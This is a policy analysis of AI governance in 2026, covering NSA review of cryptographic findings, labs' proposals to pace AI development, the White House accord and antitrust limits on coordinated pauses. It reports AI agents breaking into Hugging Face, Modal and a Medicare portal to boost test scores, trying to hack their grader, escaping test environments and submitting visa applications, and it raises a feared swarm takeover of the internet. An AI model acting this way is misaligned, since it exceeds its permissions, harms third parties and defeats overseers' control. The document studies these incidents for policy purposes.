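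The older scheme was also fairer in some ways. It had written rules, a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and an explicit right to publish. Researchers at the labs appear to have none of these in 2026.

### An agency that breaks codes and helps repair them

The NSA reads foreign communications and also protects American ones. If a lab tells the agency about a weakness in a widely used algorithm, the NSA could use it against foreign targets until they change their encryption. It therefore has a reason to delay the public warning, even though the weakness also endangers American communications and even if most of its staff want a quick repair.

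The NSA's record gives reasons both to trust and to distrust it. In the 1970s it helped IBM protect DES, a national encryption standard, against a kind of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. It also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possibility. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that the generator's designer could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, deepened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community now regards the NSA as a malicious actor.

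The government's procedure for such conflicts is the vulnerabilities equities process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers or obtains an unknown flaw notifies a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies normally have five working days to declare an interest. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, the CIA, Commerce and Homeland Security, then weighs the flaw's intelligence value against the harm to the product's users. If the board cannot reach consensus, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

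Outsiders can see little of the results. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws, but it did not reveal how many it kept secret. A count also does not measure how much one flaw can matter. The NSA reportedly used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Criminals and foreign states then used the tool, including in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

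Neither the government nor the labs have said whether the new findings went through this process, and its rules suit them poorly. The rules allow exceptions for flaws that the government learns about under a confidentiality agreement with a private company, which could cover a lab's report. They are also written for flaws that a manufacturer can patch. The closest equivalent to a manufacturer in this case is NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, but NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December and, in Soghoian's reading, did not address the private disclosures. The board's decision would not bind the labs, so without some other legal order, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish a weakness that the government wanted to keep secret.

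The December warning is some evidence that the government put defence first this time, since foreign governments can also read the NSA's advice and change their encryption. The best measure of the conflict would be the time between the labs' first report and the public warning, but the labs are withholding the dates. If Anthropic paused its research in October because of the findings, the government had known about them for at least a month before the warning. A month would be a reasonable time to check a difficult proof and brief allies, but a delay of half a year would be harder to justify.

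Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss. A version of the 1981 committee could allow this while preserving some secrecy. Cryptographers with security clearances, most of them chosen by someone other than the NSA, could see each finding at the same time as the agency and set a deadline for NIST to name the weakened algorithm. The methods could stay secret for longer, because a bank can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it.

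## The labs' request to slow down together, and the White House accord

The NSA reportedly asked three labs to stop one narrow kind of research. In the months before, people at the labs had been asking the government to help slow the general progress of AI at all the leading companies together.

### The June essay and the July letter

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet do this but was already accelerating its own development. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay ended with a call for a slowdown and raised the possibility of a pause that the labs would coordinate and somebody would verify.

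Coordination addresses the prisoner's dilemma between labs A and B. Verification matters even more for a slowdown than for a delayed release, because releases are public but outsiders cannot see how fast a lab is training its next model. Lab B could promise to slow down but still use all its computing power to train its next model, then reveal the result a year later.

In the employees' July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 signers asked Washington to support international work on technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. The blogger Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it was for preparations, not for a change of pace now. Some signers wanted more. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that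 people had to coordinate to slow it down.

The signers were right that the tools do not exist. Limiting the pace of progress requires a shared way to measure it, but the labs' policies measure it differently. If automation had tripled a lab's pace since 2024, the lab would have passed Anthropic's threshold (a doubling) but not OpenAI's (a fivefold increase).

### The summer's incidents and OpenAI's pauses

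Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident.

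Some of these cases took a long time to come out. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government heard about it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". This was a change for Altman, whom Axios described as a leading supporter of acceleration.

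OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This pause and the two-week stoppage of some training after the Hugging Face breach are good evidence that a lab can stop alone for days or weeks when it doubts its control over its own models. They are weak evidence about whether labs would slow down to give the rest of society time to prepare, which would take much longer and benefit the lab less. OpenAI's rivals had no duty to stop at the same time, and OpenAI restarted as soon as it was satisfied with its own containment.

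### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the fullest version of the request, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents at OpenAI had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

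The essay defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers intend. Training and technical progress would continue. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators verify that the lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone, and called on governments to require it of other labs.
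2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

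The main legal difficulty with the second step is antitrust law, because Amodei was in effect asking the government to let rivals discuss how fast each should go.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the first step would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. This is the verification that the June essay called for. In the game between A and B, if evaluators inside the building had a nine in ten chance of noticing a broken promise, a penalty of just over 1.1 would be enough to deter it, compared with 10 if the chance were one in ten. A government could credibly threaten the smaller penalty.

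Anthropic agreed to be monitored but did not promise to slow down on its own, which is consistent with its February policy. If the same evaluators worked inside several labs, they would resemble the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023. They would know which labs were keeping their promises, but unlike that auditor, they could not order a pause, and each lab would probably insist on keeping its secrets from the others.

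Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because, he said, the models were then too weak to teach researchers much. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought a slowdown made sense now because today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can examine. Even an extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if labs spent it on alignment.

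The last condition matters because a lab that slowed its training but moved its researchers to new products would delay the danger without reducing it. Evaluators would therefore need to check how the lab used the extra time as well as how fast it was training.

### The replies from the labs and the White House

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This is true of evaluators and anything else a lab can do alone, but it does not address Amodei's second step, because a joint limit on the pace of progress is an agreement between competitors.

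Musk also responded favourably, and within days several other industry leaders said development needed to slow. Just before the agreement, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, hoped the industry would start to define success as airlines do, by going a long time without a crash.

Neither President Trump nor David Sacks seemed receptive to a limit that the government would help to set. On 14 September, two days after the essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Sacks had helped to stop the signing of the executive order in May. When the labs later signed a voluntary accord, he credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution"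 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### China and the length of the lead

The administration refused mainly because it feared losing to China. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing could give the labs time without sacrificing the American lead. How much time they could gain this way depends on how long the lead is.

Suppose American labs would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months at their present pace. If China's labs are seven to eight months behind, as Rosen and Covino estimated, the Chinese labs would reach it in 19 or 20 months. If the American labs halved their pace to gain a year, they would reach it in 24 months, four or five months after the Chinese. An American slowdown can therefore gain at most seven or eight months before China takes the lead, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

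This calculation assumes that Chinese labs keep up their pace. They might slow too if they progress partly by learning from American models, or if export controls leave them short of chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposed "holding the line on export controls" alongside talks with China. Still, labs in democratic countries probably could not gain more than a year unless Chinese labs slowed too, which makes the third step more necessary than its last place on the list suggests.

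Amodei described several possible agreements with authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

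The comparison is only partly reassuring. A country with fewer missiles could still deter an attack, but a country that secretly ignored a limit on the pace of AI development might gain a lead that the other could not close. Training runs are also harder to count than missiles.

Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even though his summit with Xi Jinping in September had made some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). However, in November Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow either country's labs.

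### Self-interest and self-policing

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's claim that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objected to who was making the proposal. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

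An equal slowdown would tend to keep the labs in their current order for as long as it lasted, which favors the leader over labs that are catching up. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms. But it does not show that the company invented the danger, and Musk and Altman had no obvious reason to help Anthropic stay ahead.

In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that a lab can put off some commercial plans. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was still under pressure to show them progress.

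Karpf's more damaging objection is to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks alongside the staff. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in can report a broken promise, which may embarrass the company but doesn't force it to stop. Amodei had partly anticipated this by asking governments to make the first step compulsory for the other labs. Without such a rule, evaluators may be likely to detect a broken promise, but the lab would face no penalty for it.

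Hanley and Rao (2026) were harsher about the second step in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They also set out how to structure safety talks without waiting for better leadership in Washington. Some people who wanted a slowdown were frustrated for the opposite reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, more than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

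### How the accord came about

Seventeen days after the first essay, the White House responded with an accord that the labs had largely written. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea for an industry accord at a state dinner for Xi, while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him. He discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text, according to the reports collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

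Zuckerberg was an unlikely author of the accord. He was among those who spoke to Trump just before the president called off the signing in May, and in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. His authorship helps explain why the accord shares much with Amodei's first step and almost nothing with his second.

Trump and the executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* that day. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. The accord has one page of text and a second page for signatures.

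### Four layers of control

The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes in detail.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The lab's own controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from entering systems in unintended ways |
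| **2** | An internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that the lab fixes problems |
| **3** | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| **4** | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and make sure the lab fixes problems |

The accord covers more than the NSA's review. It applies to models during training, so it could reach an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attacks, and it includes biological and chemical risks. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With a working fourth layer, OpenAI's board could have heard such warnings and insisted on a response.

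The accord is much weaker on what a lab must do when its controls fail. It has no capability threshold and no rule for delaying a release or stopping training. An auditor could find that a lab's model helps novices grow a pathogen and that the lab's filters catch half the attempts. The lab's directors should then make sure it improves the filters, but they could keep selling the model in the meantime. The auditors report to the lab's own board, so other labs would not learn of the result, and the accord creates no duty to inform the government.

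The accord is also looser than Amodei's plan on outside evaluation. He wanted a team of evaluators with continuous access like an employee's, while the accord would allow a firm that visits once a year and reads the documents it is given. Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps", which is fair, though the steps are not equivalent.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which is the closest the accord comes to coordination. But discussing how to test a model is very different from agreeing when to release it, and the closer the companies come to discussing release dates, the more they need the legal permission that Amodei asked for.

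### Who signed, and what happens to a lab that ignores it

Six companies signed. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Microsoft had agreed in May to another voluntary scheme, which lets CAISI test its models. xAI could sign even though its own policy set no conditions for halting development, because the accord does not call for any.

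The accord includes no penalty, timeline or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He said it was "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Unlike the accord, a constitution normally comes with courts that can rule on violations. If a signatory never appoints an outside auditor, the accord gives the other five no remedy beyond raising the matter at their next meeting.

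The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use an existing power against a lab that signed the accord and then ignored it. The commission has long acted against companies that break public promises about privacy, on the grounds that they deceived their customers, and it could try the same argument here. Much would depend on what the lab had told its customers. Deception would also be hard to prove because the accord is loosely worded and sets no date for the controls a company "should" establish.

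The signatories disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Its text acknowledges that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense, although the companies committed to them regardless. Sacks and Trump, by contrast, treated self-policing as the policy itself. Basu concluded that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's safety failures.

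### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the lunch, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

| Leader | Main job | Why the job matters here |
|---|---|---|
| **Jay Clayton**, chair | Director of National Intelligence | ODNI can combine secret information about threats |
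| **Andrew Ferguson** | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | The commission enforces competition law |
| **Emil Michael**, a vice chair | Defense undersecretary and chief technology officer | The NSA is part of his department |
| **Scott Kupor** | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | His office is setting up the reserve of outside AI experts |

Choosing Clayton gives the intelligence director part of the central role that Rosen and Covino proposed in May. None of the force's leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models. Trump said the force would consult the AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

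Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the internet as early as March, so if the force used all its time, about a month would be left to put any decision into effect.

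The meeting led to three assignments. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

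The force's leaders had already warned the labs that week that late notification, inadequate corrections and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

### What an incident reporting system could change

The Medicare breach shows why early reporting matters. OpenAI's agent breached a government system, and that government did not know for about three months. If labs had to report such a breach within, say, three days, other labs could look for the same behaviour in their agents, and government agencies could check their networks. The warning from the force's leaders suggests they understand this. But no rule sets a deadline for reporting or defines which incidents count.

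The planned system also appears to respond to things that have already gone wrong. A biological capability that labs A and B discover in careful tests is neither a breach nor a hack. Unless Michael counts such results among the "other" problems, the force will have the same gap as PPD-41, whose procedures start only after an attack.

Labs also have to decide whether it is safe to report. Hersman proposed a firewall between warnings and punishment, but the force's membership makes one hard to build. A senior official of the Pentagon, which declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, will run the system that receives the reports, and the head of an agency that can sue companies also sits on the force. Some fear of punishment is useful if it deters labs from hiding incidents, but if labs fear being punished for reporting them, the next lab will call its lawyers before it reports.

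The force appears to have published neither the risk report nor the terms of the reporting system by early December. It still had more than half of its 120 days left, so this is not yet a sign of failure. Most accounts attribute the response to the cryptographic findings to the NSA, and there is no public sign that the force organised it. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This makes it less likely that the force will recommend binding limits.

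### What the labs asked for and what they got

| | Amodei's plan | The accord | The force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | The labs, with government support | Zuckerberg and Huang, with the White House | The White House; Clayton chairs |
| **What triggers action** | The general pace of progress | Nothing specific; controls run all the time | Incidents that labs report |
| **Which measures follow** | Embedded evaluators, common standards, limits on pace | Controls, audits and board oversight | A risk report and a reporting system |
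| **Which labs** | All frontier labs in democracies, then others | Six signatories | No public list |
| **Legal authority** | New duties, and permission for rivals to talk | None | The president's instructions; no new rules |
| **How anyone checks** | Evaluators inside each lab | An auditor who reports to the lab's board | The labs' own reports |
| **How it ends** | No fixed end; evaluators confirm each lab's safeguards | No date | 120 days to settle policy |

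The accord gave the labs a weaker form of Amodei's first step. Anthropic has gone further on its own and by November had begun working with embedded evaluators. Neither the accord nor the force's published plans include the second step, a joint limit on the pace of progress. On the third step, the White House offered a hotline with China but not the broader cooperation Amodei wanted.

The second step is also where labs most need the government, because a lab cannot safely agree with a rival that both will train more slowly. A lab can hire auditors, admit evaluators and report its own incidents without anyone's permission, and Altman was right that it need not wait for a law to do so. In the game between A and B, the accord helps each lab's directors see better what their own company is doing, but it does not change the reward for going faster than the other lab.

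In November, Amodei responded to this gap by proposing principles for legislation, including limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. The force could act sooner on a smaller part of the problem, because Ferguson leads one of the two federal agencies that would decide whether to sue labs for agreeing to slow down.

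## Antitrust law: what rival labs may agree, and how the government can permit more

On 18 September 2026, four customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the labs in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that they had already agreed to slow down. Six days earlier, Dario Amodei had asked the government to let rival labs discuss their pace. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it risky for competitors to hold back together, even for good reasons.

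### The subscribers' lawsuit

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. Their main argument about harm is that a subscription is worth less if the companies agree to improve the product more slowly than competition would make them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and a court order against the coordination.

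Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, inside witnesses or minutes of meetings. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the favourable replies from other lab leaders as acceptance. On 14 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead without permission.

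They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that each lab may slow down by itself, lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption. They object only to the labs deciding together, which they call a "shortcut".

None of the four companies commented immediately, but their simplest defence is that they never agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, not to train more slowly, and nobody has published a joint limit or a start date. Lehane's statement is harder for the companies to explain, though several weeks of joint work could have been about testing.

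The companies could also argue that they were asking the government for help, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961. Finally, the plaintiffs have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worse. OpenAI paused some work two days after they sued, but it did so because one of its own models had gained internet access.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for proposing an anticompetitive agreement to a rival, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, because the company's chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its main rival. Subscribers could not sue over such an invitation alone.

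No ruling in *Buist* appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Eleven days after the plaintiffs sued, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which commits them to meet regularly about standards. The accord does not limit how fast any company develops AI, so it adds little to the plaintiffs' case, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will want to know what the companies discuss at those meetings.

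### What section 1 forbids

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, companies may not make agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

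A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in June that a joint pause risks the same treatment because courts usually put agreements to limit output in this category. Felstead cited *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a Supreme Court case on limits to televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason instead in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI labs would struggle to use that exception, since each can make and sell a model without its rivals.

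Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices first. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not ask whether competition was bad for a particular industry. The Court reached this conclusion without finding that cheap engineering was safe. An industry that thinks it deserves different treatment has to persuade Congress. The Court left the society free to seek a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, because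 such a rule would help clients compare engineers honestly.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The possible harm from AI differs mainly in scale, and the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people might die.

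### Sharing tests for biological risk

Suppose labs A and B exchange their methods for testing whether a model helps people with basic biology training plan how to produce a pathogen. Each lab gives the other its test questions, scoring rules and advice on recruiting volunteers. Each remains free to decide what to do with the results.

This agreement does not limit prices or output, so a court would almost certainly judge it under the rule of reason. A plaintiff would first have to show harm to competition, and would struggle to do so because subscribers lose nothing when two labs use a better test. The labs could also show a benefit, since one lab's testers may notice a danger that the other lab's testers overlook.

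Labs already cooperate in similar ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. The paper also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing arrangement in March 2025, but few details are public.

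The labs could still face antitrust problems over other information they share along with the tests. If lab B learns that lab A will test a new model in the second week of March, B can guess when A plans to release it and may feel less pressure to hurry. The labs should therefore leave out release dates, prices and customers, or give their results to an outside body that publishes only the methods.

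A common standard based on those tests carries a different risk, which is that labs could use it to exclude competitors. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the association's model code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability. Closed labs could similarly write a biological test that no open-weight model could pass, whether or not the test measured a real danger. Their legal risk would be lower if developers of open models and independent scientists helped to write it.

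If A and B also agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level, their legal position is very different, because each lab has given up its freedom to decide whether to release such a model and the agreement now limits output.

### A six-month cap on training compute

Now suppose the four defendants agree that for six months none of them will start a training run larger than 10 units of computing power, the size of A's largest run so far. They want time for safety research to catch up.

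The cap is meant to make better models arrive later than they would under competition, and courts and officials care about competition in research as well as in sales. That weakens an argument the labs could make, that the cap doesn't limit output because they would keep selling their existing models and could still improve new ones with better methods. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled that year without a trial, so the case set no precedent, but it shows how the government can treat a joint slowdown in research.

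If a court did use the rule of reason, the plaintiffs could easily describe the harm, since customers would wait longer for better products. The labs would naturally reply that racing is dangerous, but that is very close to the argument that failed in *Professional Engineers*. They might do better to argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, and that time for independent checks makes the product more trustworthy. The plaintiffs would then respond that not every lab had to stop, because testing each model and holding back only those that fail would be less restrictive and give customers the same assurance.

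The cap would probably be illegal, and the labs' best case would be for a narrower agreement. Felstead reached a similar conclusion about the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. If a statute required the pause, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

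Notification, verification and penalties make a pause work, but they are also the best proof that the labs made an agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce the illegal terms of a contract, so a lab could not collect an agreed fine from a rival that broke the cap.

### The cost of being sued

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a convicted individual can go to prison for up to ten years. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a federal promise not to prosecute or sue the labs would remove only some of their legal risk.

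Suppose subscribers sued and a jury decided that an illegal slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less for six months. With 10 million subscribers, the damages would be $60 million, which the law would triple to $180 million. A company that hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion could afford that. At $10 a month, the tripled damages would be a more serious $1.8 billion, but a court order ending the cooperation might affect the labs' plans more than the damages would.

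In the game between labs A and B, antitrust law can penalise the labs for agreeing to hold back, even though each gets 3 if both hold back and only 1 if both release. If they can hold back only by agreement, and the agreement exposes each to an expected legal cost of more than 2, they are better off releasing. A government that wants the labs to hold back has to remove that cost as well as penalise release.

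### A letter from the Justice Department

The quickest way for companies to reduce their antitrust risk is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they plan to do, and the department's antitrust division either says whether it currently intends to sue or declines to take a position. It publishes the request and the reply, except for confidential business details. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

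Some precedents are close to what the labs need. In 2000 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cybersecurity threats through the Electric Power Research Institute. In 2020 it gave the same answer to six makers of Covid-19 antibody treatments that wanted to share information about their factories and supplies, but not their prices. Early in the pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information.

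A letter would suit the exchange of biological tests well. It would not protect the labs from *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and the department can later change its position. It also covers only planned conduct, so OpenAI could not get a letter for the weeks of joint work it had already done. For the compute cap, the department might refuse to promise anything, and a judge could still find the cap illegal even if the letter were favourable.

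General guidelines would save each group of labs from having to ask. The Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in 2024, before the argument over pacing began, in a submission to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that Felstead quotes. In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several replies asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would help the labs' lawyers, but judges could still disagree with the agencies' view.

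### What Congress could permit

Congress could remove the doubt about antitrust law in several ways. One is to require labs to stop at a given capability threshold, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A more modest model is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later widened to cover joint production and standard-setting bodies. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture within 90 days of signing can limit their liability to actual damages, which in the example above would be $60 million instead of $180 million. Courts must also judge such ventures under the rule of reason. A joint project on biological tests could probably use the Act already, but the compute cap could not, because with narrow exceptions the Act excludes agreements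 that restrict the partners' research outside the venture.

Congress could also exempt particular conversations, as it did for makers of vaccines and other medical countermeasures in a 2006 law on pandemic preparedness. That law let companies meet under the health department's supervision and ask the attorney general for a limited exemption for what they agreed. A similar law for AI could let labs discuss how to respond to a biological capability without letting them discuss prices or ordinary release dates.

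### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but the companies' later request was apparently wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers.

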